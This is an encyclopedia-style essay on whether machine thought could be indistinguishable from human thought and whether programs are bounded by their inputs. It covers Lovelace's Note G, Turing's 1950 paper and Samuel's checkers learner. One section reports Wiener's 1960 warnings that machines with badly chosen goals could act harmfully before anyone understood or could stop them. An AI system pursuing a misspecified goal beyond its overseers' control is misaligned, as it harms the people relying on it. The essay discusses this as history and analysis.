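# Whether machine thought could be indistinguishable from human thought, and whether programs are bounded by their inputs

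## The two claims and the terms they need

Philosophers of mind and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines to do what takes intelligence in people, have long argued over whether a machine could think as people do. Much of the argument concerns two claims. The first is that a machine that reproduced human cognition (perceiving, remembering, reasoning, using language) could become indistinguishable from a human thinker. The second, the input-bound claim, is that no programmed system can exceed its inputs, so a computer returns only what its designers, program and data supplied. Ada Lovelace gave the input-bound claim its best-known wording in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage was planning, could do only what people know how to order it to perform. Turing (1950) made the idea of indistinguishability famous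 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a text game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

In rough outline, the case for indistinguishability starts from the premise that thinking depends on what happens in a brain. If someone could describe that activity fully enough, as a table of states and what follows each one, a computer could work through the table and give the answers the person would have given. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to the next, well enough that a questioner could not tell them apart. He granted that the nervous system is not a machine of that kind, but he thought the difference would not show in typed answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* expresses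 doubt that his reasons establish this last claim.

People often use the input-bound claim to argue against the claim that machine thought could be indistinguishable from human thought. In a discussion on the news and analysis site Mind Matters (2020), one speaker counts the objection that grew out of Lovelace's remark among the most popular objections to thinking machines. Its first premise is that people sometimes originate things, such as a proof or a tune that nobody gave them. Its second is that programmed systems never do, because they cannot exceed their inputs. It would follow that a programmed system must fall short of a person somewhere, and that a patient enough questioner could find where.

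The argument works only if "exceed" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means producing output that does not follow from the inputs, the objector has to show that human thoughts do not follow from heredity, upbringing and experience, which is hard to establish. If it means doing better than one's teachers, many people never meet that standard, yet nobody concludes that they do not think. The two claims could also both be true, if people turned out to be bound by their inputs as well. Both could be false too, since a system might outdo its makers at some task and still be easy to tell from a human.

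### Program, specification, input and training data

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes Turing's mathematical model of this process. At every step, the symbol in front of the machine and the state it is in determine what it does next.

A specification states what the designer wants a program to do, but not how. "Given a whole number n, print the nth prime number" is a specification, and many different programs meet it. Programs also do things that no specification asks for, such as when they have bugs. So a person who says that a computer does only what its designer told it to do may mean the designer's instructions or what the designer wanted, and these can differ.

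Input is anything that reaches the program from outside, such as a number, a question or a camera image. Random values, like dice throws, also count as input. Turing described computers with a random element and remarked that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of pi.

The designers of a learned system write a training program rather than most of the rules that govern the system's behaviour. The program runs the system, which contains many adjustable numbers, on a set of examples called the training data. It measures how far each output is from the desired one and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their numbers this way, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Other systems adjust their numbers according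 to results, such as games won and lost.

For a learned system, "input" can therefore mean only what a user types, or it can also include the training program and the training data. The input-bound claim has to count all of these as input. Otherwise, a chatbot's ability to use French would refute it, since no programmer wrote the French into the system and the user did not supply it.

### Five readings of the input-bound claim

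The claim has at least five readings, and a very small program is enough to show how they differ. The Python program below meets the specification about primes.

```python
target = int(input())
found, n = 0, 1
while found < target:
    n = n + 1
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n and n % d != 0:
        d = d + 1
    if d * d > n:
        found = found + 1
print(n)
```

Given 10,000, the program goes through the whole numbers from 2 upward. It tries to divide each one by 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to its square root, and counts those that none of these divides evenly. When the count reaches 10,000, it prints the current number, 104,729, which PrimePages' *104729* (2002) gives as the ten-thousandth prime. Suppose the programmer had never seen this number, which appears nowhere in the program's ten lines.

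On the causation reading, the input-bound claim is that program and input together fix the output. Here, the ten-line program and the number 10,000 allow only one output on any computer that works properly. If a program throws dice, the throws also help fix the output, so a defender of the claim will want to count them as input. It is unclear how much this reading would prove against machines, because the same question arises about people.

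On the foresight reading, designers can tell in advance what their system will do. The prime program's author could foresee that the answer would be a prime and roughly how large it would be, but not its digits. A programmer's blog post, *#7* (2015), limits the size of the neighbouring 10,001st prime using the fact that the nth prime is less than n(ln n + ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula puts the 10,001st prime below 114,319.2 and the 10,000th below about 114,307. With enough paper, however, the author could have done by hand everything the machine did. If that counts as being able to foresee the output, the foresight reading is hard to distinguish from the causation reading. If it does not, the program and its input fix an output that the author did not foresee, and moving from causation to foresight needs a further argument.

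The information reading is harder to pin down. It holds that the output contains nothing that was not already in the program and the input. Logically, 104,729 was already in the ten lines, because it follows from the definition of a prime and the number 10,000, much as a theorem follows from its axioms. The program is a complete recipe for the digits, and the recipe can be even shorter. *10001st Prime Number* (Senn, 2022) gets the next prime with one line of the language Raku, using the language's built-in test for primes. Yet a person who has read the ten lines cannot name the last digit of the answer until they run them. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to the fallacy of assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. Whether the output adds information in this example depends on whether the measure of information takes the work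 of computing into account.

A fourth reading is that a system cannot perform a task better than the people who made or taught it. The prime program carries out more than two million divisions before it stops. A person following the same route at ten seconds a division would need over seven months without sleep, and would almost certainly make a mistake. The program is much faster and more accurate than its author. A defender of the claim can answer that the author can do every step just as well, and lacks only time and patience. Testing this reading therefore requires specifying the task, the measure, and the people the machine is compared with. For a learned system, these might be its programmers, the average person whose work is in the training data, or the best of those people.

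The last reading is authorship, the view that the designer deserves the credit for anything good or new in the output. If a program outputs 104,729 as the 10,000th prime, most people would say that the programmer found this out with the help of a computer, as an astronomer finds a comet with the help of a telescope. Credit is a little harder to assign if the programmer typed in the program and left, and a stranger later supplied the number 10,000. Turing expected his critics to adopt this reading after admitting that machines surprise people, and to say that the surprise reflects "no credit on the machine". Measuring the output does not by itself answer them, since two people can agree on every fact about what the program did and still disagree about who deserves the credit.

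### Four standards of indistinguishability

The meaning of "indistinguishable" varies just as much. The weakest common standard is a typed conversation of limited length, such as five minutes or an hour. A machine meets it if a judge who converses with both the machine and a person cannot reliably tell which is which.

A much harder standard takes in all of a person's behaviour, including what the body does. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has a simple illustration of the gap. A correspondent might put a blue object in the envelope and ask for a comment on its colour, and a computer without senses would have nothing to go on. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges tests of this sort as a ladder, from words alone through everything a robot could do in the world to the workings of the body and finally its physical make-up. Even on the rung for words he asks for more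 than one session. The machine must be able to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, and with many different people. (Versions of the test that include bodily behaviour often go by the name of the total Turing test.)

Two systems can also give the same answers but reach them differently. A pocket calculator and a ten-year-old both work out that 7 × 8 is 56, but the child takes longer over it than over 2 × 3 and occasionally says 54. The third standard requires a machine to go through the same steps as a person, and so to make the same errors and take correspondingly longer over the same problems. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn calls this strong equivalence. Nobody can watch the steps directly, so researchers infer them from evidence such as processing times, the relative complexity of tasks and what people report about their own thinking. The paper *Confirmation and the Computational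 Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between rival models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, applying this standard also requires studying the brain. This correspondence is a strong requirement, and it depends on a contested view of how mental processes relate to brain processes.

The strictest standard is the same physical organisation. A program on an ordinary computer fails it whatever the program does, because a computer is not built like a brain. Harnad illustrates the difference between standards by imagining nine friends who turn out, after forty years, to be artificial. None of them ever gave cause for suspicion in conversation or action. Three have insides that work differently from ours. Three have synthetic organs that function exactly as ours do, so a surgeon could swap parts between them and us. The other three match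 us down to the last electron. Harnad holds that outward behaviour, including what the body does, is the right target for a science of the mind, and that the stricter standards are too demanding.

Results about conversation and behaviour always depend on the judge, the test and the length of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the time allowed, the number of exchanges and the judge's chance of a correct identification as "adjustable parameters" of Turing's test. The speaker on Mind Matters says that a two-second test would be meaningless, that thirty seconds would give a machine a chance, and that admitting only lay judges perverts the original test. Results also depend on the questions. Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the associations a person builds up over a lifetime in the world,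 would expose any computer that had not lived such a life. He thinks they could reveal even physical differences between the candidates, though the judge sees only text.

For the same reasons, a failure to find a difference does not show that there is none. The judge may have asked the wrong questions or stopped too soon, or there may have been too few games. A judge who can pick out the machine 60% of the time will be right about 12 times in 20 games, but someone tossing a coin will do at least that well in about one series out of four. Twenty games therefore cannot separate a modest ability from luck, though a thousand could. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist fooled half of its judges, but the encyclopedia gives the result little weight because the trial was so small. One reliable difference is enough to show that a machine is distinguishable. Many failures to find one, by expert judges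 with plenty of time, make a large difference unlikely but do not rule out a small one, or one that nobody thought to look for.

Meeting any of these standards would leave open whether the machine has experiences, that is, whether there is something it is like to be that machine. Turing did not think he had to settle this question to discuss his game, and Harnad holds that no empirical test could settle it.

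## Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer, 1843 to 1951

Lovelace's remark comes from Note G, the last of seven notes she attached to her 1843 English translation of *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, wrote the original in French in 1842, as an account of lectures Babbage gave in Turin in 1840 on his planned engine. Menabrea began by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. Lovelace's remark concerns where the engine stands in relation to that division.

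### What Note G claims

Lovelace opens Note G of *Notes by the Translator* by warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers. People tend to overrate a new thing, she writes, and then to undervalue it when they discover their mistake. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new relations or truths. Its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

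Most paraphrases of Lovelace's remark have the engine doing *only* what people know how to order it to do. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Adding it does not grossly distort her meaning, since she had denied in the previous sentence that the engine originates anything. But in the second sentence as written, and in most of the rest of the notes, she describes how much the engine can do.

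A lot depends on what people have to know before they can give the order. For Lovelace they need to know the operations, and they need not know the results. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine needed starting figures that a person had already worked out, whereas the Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of steps and some arbitrary numbers to apply them to. Her main example is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in many formulas. In her numbering they are B1, B3, B5 and so on, and each one follows from those before it by the rule

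0 = A0 + A1·B1 + A3·B3 + … + B(2n−1).

The A's depend only on n. A0 is −½ × (2n−1)/(2n+1), and A1 is n. When n is 1, A0 is −1/6, so B1 must be 1/6. When n is 2, A0 is −3/10 and A1 is 2, which gives 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B3, so B3 is −1/30. The engine would continue indefinitely, using each result to get the next. At certain points it would test whether a quantity had reached zero to determine whether to finish that number or go on calculating. Someone could prepare all the cards without knowing the fiftieth number.

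Lovelace saw this as a large part of the engine's value. In Note F she discusses a published table of about 295 coefficients for the moon's motion, in which earlier calculators disagreed about the sign of 14 and agreed exactly on only 101 of the rest. She thought the engine would eliminate calculation errors like these. She also says people could make up laws for series and obtain results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", although she expected this to have little practical use.

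So Lovelace's view is closer to the authorship reading of the input-bound claim, with something of the information reading in her phrase "what we are already acquainted with". She did not hold the foresight reading, because she expected the engine to produce numbers that nobody knew, or the performance reading, because she expected it to calculate more reliably than people. Her remark about music in Note A fits this interpretation. She wrote that the engine might compose elaborate pieces if the relations between pitched sounds could be put into a form it could work on. Someone would still have to supply the laws of harmony. She does not discuss a machine that changes its own method as a result of experience.

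### Hartree's qualification

A century later, the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree brought her remark into the debate about electronic computers. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes a letter Hartree sent to the *Times* in November 1946 to object to the term "electronic brain". He wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by the people who set them up. He quoted Lovelace in support in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, and was apparently the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work.

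Hartree then added, in a passage Turing quoted at length, that her statement did not rule out building electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or equipment with something like a conditioned reflex that could serve as a basis for learning. He called it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether this was possible in principle, and said only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this property. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace’s Objection*, presents him as using her notes to play down the idea that computers might acquire distinctively human abilities. That may well have been his aim, but in this passage he makes a claim only about the machines of his time and leaves the general question open.

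Turing declared himself in "thorough agreement" and went further. He argued that if some machine that moves in definite steps can think for itself in Hartree's sense, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed, because a digital computer can mimic any machine of this kind. This holds whether or not Lovelace or Babbage ever thought of the argument. Hartree had asked what sort of equipment people could build, and Turing made it a question about programs. His argument does not establish that any digital machine can think for itself.

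### Novelty and surprise

One variant of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying familiar principles. His reply bears on causation and authorship, because if having been taught is enough to lose credit for a work, a composer who studied harmony loses it too. Later writers developed the point that people also have inputs. However, Turing's reply is about people and gives no example of a machine doing something new. An objector could also accept that most human work grows from teaching and still maintain that some of it does not.

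Turing thought a better variant of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", since he could answer it directly. Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had assumed it, and be startled by the result. A more impressive example elsewhere in the paper is a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

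Both cases are evidence against the foresight reading if it is about what people actually foresee. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people *could* foresee everything given enough care and time. Turing could have checked the voltage. The people guessing at the sixteen-figure program did not have the program, but its author did and could have worked out any reply by hand.

The more serious criticism is that surprise is a fact about the observer. Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, calls Turing's surprises trivial, because people expect to make mistakes in calculation and because the surprise comes entirely from how the recipient interprets the result. She contrasts them with "co-produced" surprises, which also depend on someone's effort to originate something. In *What got lost in translation*, she adds that surprise is not usually a sign of originality,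 since a rainbow can fill people with wonder.

Turing had foreseen part of this. To critics who would give the machine no credit for a surprise, he answered that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative act when it comes from a man or a book as when it comes from a machine. This seems right, but it weakens his case. A book may surprise its reader, and nobody concludes that the book thought of its contents. If the observer always has to contribute something, then the observer can infer very little about the source from being surprised. *The Lovelace Effect* separates the observer's reaction from its source by using its title to name situations in which users perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. Users can perceive it that way whether or not the computer originated anything.

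Delacroix is therefore right that surprise is not a good test of origination, though the narrower point about foresight still holds. She holds that origination requires creative autonomy, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* describes as the ability to question and change given rules or conventions. A pupil who has mastered long division has only "operational" autonomy. Her standard is harder to apply than surprise, because an observer cannot easily tell whether a pupil or a machine has questioned a rule or has followed a further rule about when to change it.

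Turing traced the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the false assumption that people see all the consequences of a fact at once, which leads them to find "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". This reply to the information reading is better than the reply from surprise because it does not depend on anyone's reaction. It counts against anyone who argues that an output adds nothing because it follows from the input, but not against Lovelace, who thought that an engine able to work out unknown consequences might have almost incalculable value.

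The mathematician Max Newman raised a practical side of this point in a BBC discussion in January 1952. He said he could in an hour or two write a routine to analyse chess completely and find the best move, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Solving a problem, he said, meant solving it within a reasonable time. Turing replied that this time factor was the one question involving "all the real technical difficulty".

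### Teaching a child machine

The philosopher Darren Abramson argues that Turing's real answer to Lovelace is what he wrote about learning. The layout of Turing's paper supports this reading. Turing ends his discussion of her objection by postponing "this whole question" to the section on learning machines, and he returns to her near the start of that section. Delacroix also treats learning as a separate answer from surprise, and a more promising one.

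In Lovelace's picture, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared this to an atomic pile below critical size, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few, he thought, were super-critical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too.

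If each idea leads on average to m more, one idea from outside leads to a total of 1 + m + m² + … ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9, and it grows without limit once m reaches 1. But the comparison needs a way of counting ideas, and Turing did not offer one. For example, a few cards would make Lovelace's engine print Bernoulli numbers forever, but few people would call the printout a theory. Turing said that the passage was not a convincing argument and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

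Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish a program for an adult mind, if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster than evolution.

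Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing noted that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore wanted a second channel, through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

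Turing also addressed an apparent paradox in the idea of a machine that learns. If its rules describe completely how it will react whatever happens to it, learning should not be able to change them. He answered that these complete rules stay fixed and that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

Learning does not affect the causation reading, since fixed rules and a history of experience, together with any random element, still determine what the machine does. Nor does it by itself refute the information reading, because Turing's remark about rewards implies that teaching is a form of input. It is a stronger objection to the foresight reading. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine, Turing wrote, will often be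 "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He thought the view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do "appears strange in face of this".

This reply is also the closest to what Lovelace wrote. Her engine could do only what people already knew a method for, but someone who teaches a machine needs only to recognise good behaviour. Turing described learning as a search and illustrated it with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone can check that 81 is right without having known the answer. Credit is harder to assign after such a search, because the teacher set the standard but did not supply the answer.

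According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing said in a lecture in Manchester in about 1951 that a machine able to learn by experience would be much more impressive than one that kept repeating the same mistake. But he added that it would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like having a man inside the machine, to arrange the machine's experiences so that it automatically developed into a form intended in advance. The paper concludes that programs written out beforehand remain open to Lovelace's objection and are irrelevant to Turing's test.

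The condition is sensible, but it is hard to say exactly what it rules out, because schools also arrange children's experiences with intended results in mind. Presumably the answer depends on how much of the final behaviour the teacher settled beforehand. By 1950 Turing had taught only one child machine "a few things", by a method he considered too unorthodox to count as a real success.

### The imitation game as Turing wrote it

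The paper, published in the journal *Mind* in October 1950, answers nine objections, including one based on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. The imitation game is the shared basis for most of these arguments. In its first form, which Turing presents before introducing a machine, the players are a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. Ideally the answers arrive by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.

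A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he offers this question in place of "Can machines think?" Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, takes this to mean that the machine's score should be compared with the man's. On his reading, if men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also does so in 30 has matched them, even though interrogators identify it correctly in the other 70. If men succeed in 45, the same machine falls short. Turing did not say how often he expected the men to succeed.

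Turing was not consistent about who plays alongside the machine. Later in the 1950 paper a man takes the woman's part, so some commentators ask whether the machine is supposed to pass for a woman or for a human being. Copeland thinks the second is far more likely. In the 1952 broadcast Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man and will pass "only if the pretence is reasonably convincing", and in a broadcast of May 1951 the question was whether a computer can "imitate a brain". Gonçalves finds four different pairings in the 1950 paper and no mention of how many interrogators a trial would need. He concludes that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and varying its conditions. This explains the loose rules well, but Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described".

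Turing's choice of conversation as the test is relevant to Lovelace's objection. He had earlier used chess as his example, and Gonçalves traces the change to discussions in Manchester in 1949. There the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because people can specify its rules, so a machine can play it automatically. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation in the same way. Turing also compared the game, with the second witness left out, to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Follow-up questions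 like these make it harder to pass with stored answers.

Turing thought that a program could also hide abilities that would give it away as a machine. In one of his sample exchanges, the question is 34,957 plus 70,764, and the answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. A programmer could put in such errors on purpose, but Turing expected a machine that had learned to imitate a person to make human mistakes without special coaching.

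His forecast comes later in the paper and is separate from the rules. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, to play the game well. By this he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In the 1952 broadcast he repeated that the judges should not be experts on machines. According to Gonçalves, promoters of practical tests picked up this version because it leaves the least unspecified, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) dates the emergence of such tests to the early 1990s. (Experimenters have since run the game with language models.)

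Turing's 70% figure is a prediction about programming around 2000. He never says that a machine passes if interrogators are wrong 30% of the time. That would be a strange standard of indistinguishability, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time, and one who is right in seven games out of ten can tell the machine from the person over a long series.

Turing also accepted that a machine could think without being indistinguishable from a person. It might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does, and such a machine could lose the imitation game. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He added that building machines would never produce a man, and that the result would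 be "another species of the thinking genus".

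## Programs that learn and the first formal limits, 1959 to 1974

In 1950, Turing's case for machines that learn rested on one child machine, to which he had taught a few things. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had been writing checkers programs since the early 1950s, provided better evidence in 1959. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that, after eight or ten hours of play, a computer could "learn to play a better game of checkers" than the person who wrote its program.

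### How Samuel's program learned

Nobody knew a method that guaranteed at least a draw at checkers, and a computer could not try every line of play. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached.

To compute the score, the program took the difference between the two sides on several features of the board, such as the number of moves available. It multiplied each difference by a weight and added up the results. Piece advantage counted most, with two kings worth three ordinary men.

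To choose a move, the program worked backwards from the scored positions at the far end of its search. It kept the highest score where it was the machine's turn and the lowest where it was the opponent's, assuming the opponent would pick the move worst for the machine. The score that reached the starting position is called the backed-up score. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead and went further when captures were pending, up to a limit of twenty. It took about thirty seconds per move.

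Samuel supplied 38 features besides piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not know which mattered, how much weight they deserved, or in some cases whether a high value was good or bad. He also refused to give the program standard openings or other advice from human players.

A program that has to improve its own scoring rule can measure a position only with the rule it is trying to improve. Samuel worked around this by applying the rule to positions further ahead, where a poor rule does less harm. If the program is about to win two pieces, even a crude rule will register the gain once the search has gone past the captures. The score backed up from the search is therefore usually more reliable than the immediate score, so the program can adjust its weights to bring the immediate score closer to the backed-up one.

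The program saved the immediate score of a position, made its move, waited for the reply, and then searched ahead from the new position. It subtracted the saved score from the new backed-up score, and Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the saved score had been too low, so features that had raised that score deserved more weight and features that had lowered it deserved less.

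A small case with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the sides have equal pieces, that mobility has a weight of 8, and that control of the centre has a weight of 2. The machine has three more moves available than its opponent but two fewer pieces in the centre, so the immediate score is

8 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = 20.

After the next pair of moves, the look-ahead gives 26, so delta is +6. For each feature, the program keeps a figure between −1 and +1 that records how consistently the feature's contribution has had the same sign as delta. Mobility's contribution had the same sign this time, so a figure of 0.50 would move a sixteenth of the way towards +1, to about 0.53. The centre's contribution had the opposite sign, so a figure of 0.24 would move a sixteenth of the way towards −1, to about 0.16.

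The program then sets the weights again. The feature with the highest figure gets a fixed maximum weight, here 8. Another feature gets a quarter of the maximum if the highest figure is between two and three times its own, and an eighth if it is between three and four times its own. The ratio here has risen from about 2.1 to about 3.3, so the weight on the centre drops from 2 to 1. The same position now scores 8 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 22, and the gap has shrunk from 6 to 4.

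Closing the gap is not enough to produce good play, because a program could make its scores agree perfectly by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel pointed this out in a footnote, and he prevented it by including in the score a term for piece advantage that the program could not alter. He also had to make that term positive, so that having more pieces counted as good. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. Samuel described this sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

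For much of its training, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Three losses counted as a sign that Alpha's learning had gone wrong, and the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This was meant to move Alpha away from settings that no small change could improve but that were still far from the best.

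Samuel's first series of 28 games went as follows.

| Games | Alpha's results | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 wins, 4 losses | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 wins, 1 loss | Improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 wins, 2 losses | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 wins, 5 losses | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

The wins and losses are a poor measure of absolute strength, because Beta improved whenever it copied Alpha. Human players' comments are more informative, but they are impressions. Samuel called the learning erratic. Bad play by the opponent sometimes misled the program, and new features gained large weights on too little evidence. After he corrected these faults, a second series produced 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws, and the weights were much steadier.

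The program soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. A separate version that stored about 53,000 positions and their scores played very good openings and recognised many endgames, but its middle game hardly improved.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that an improved version of the program beat a former Connecticut champion, though one win could have been luck. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that the program had improved greatly but was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Read as a claim about performance, the input-bound claim had therefore failed by then for Samuel, who said the program played better than he did, but it still held for the best players.

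### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He thought this view led people to the dangerous conclusion that a machine made by human beings must always remain under their control.

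His own thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was the checkers programs, which he said were markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He granted that the list of factors they could consider might be rigid, but held that they showed originality in their unforeseen tactics and in the weights they gave to different parts of their strategy.

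Wiener accepted that people could probably understand the workings of any machine they made "sooner or later", but he worried that a machine might finish a task long before anyone understood its method. By then, criticism would be useless. He compared this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it.

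In several of Wiener's other examples, a machine causes harm because it carries out a badly chosen goal that someone gave it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games might find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning do not match what the country wants.

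Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. Newspapers picked up this reassuring message. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 page whose headline has "IBM Experts" promising that electronic brains pose no threat.

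Samuel defended the input-bound claim against Wiener, who had cited Samuel's own learning program, but the two were mostly addressing different readings of the claim. Samuel combined the causation and authorship readings, arguing that the program and its inputs produce the behaviour and that any purpose in it belongs to the programmer. Wiener did not deny that the program causes the behaviour. He was arguing against the performance reading, which Samuel's results had already refuted, and against the practical form of the foresight reading, which holds that designers know what a machine will do in time to stop it. Samuel himself had not foreseen the weights, and his paper describes them as unknown to the programmer.

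Wiener and Samuel did disagree about credit. Wiener called the learned weighting original, and Samuel would presumably have traced it to his own learning rule. No further test of the program could settle this, because they agreed about what it did. They also disagreed about danger, and here Samuel's argument is weak, because people may be unable to control a machine even if it has no will of its own. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and everything it does comes from a purpose that its owner put in. What Samuel called subsidiary intentions can also cause harm, since a programmer who states a goal carelessly may not see what follows from it. For example, Samuel's program would have played to lose if he had entered the wrong sign for piece advantage.

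Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. His contrast between people and machines fails if human intentions also result from heredity, upbringing and circumstances, because then, by his standard, nothing comes out of people that has not been put in. Samuel treated that possibility as absurd, at least in these passages, and gave no argument against it.

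Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession". He preferred a paper of about 1952 in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will, and he thought this conclusion was still valid. Wiener's examples of 1960 are also compatible with it, since they concern people who ask for the wrong thing or notice too late. By 1981 Samuel also expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, so he had no wish to defend a limit on their performance.

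### Good on machine judgement

The statistician I. J. Good (1962), a wartime colleague of Turing's, recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* a cliché of early computing conferences, that a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do" unless it breaks down. He wrote that the cliché had been useful for explaining early computers to newcomers but had begun to "wear thin" now that programs could play draughts and prove simple theorems.

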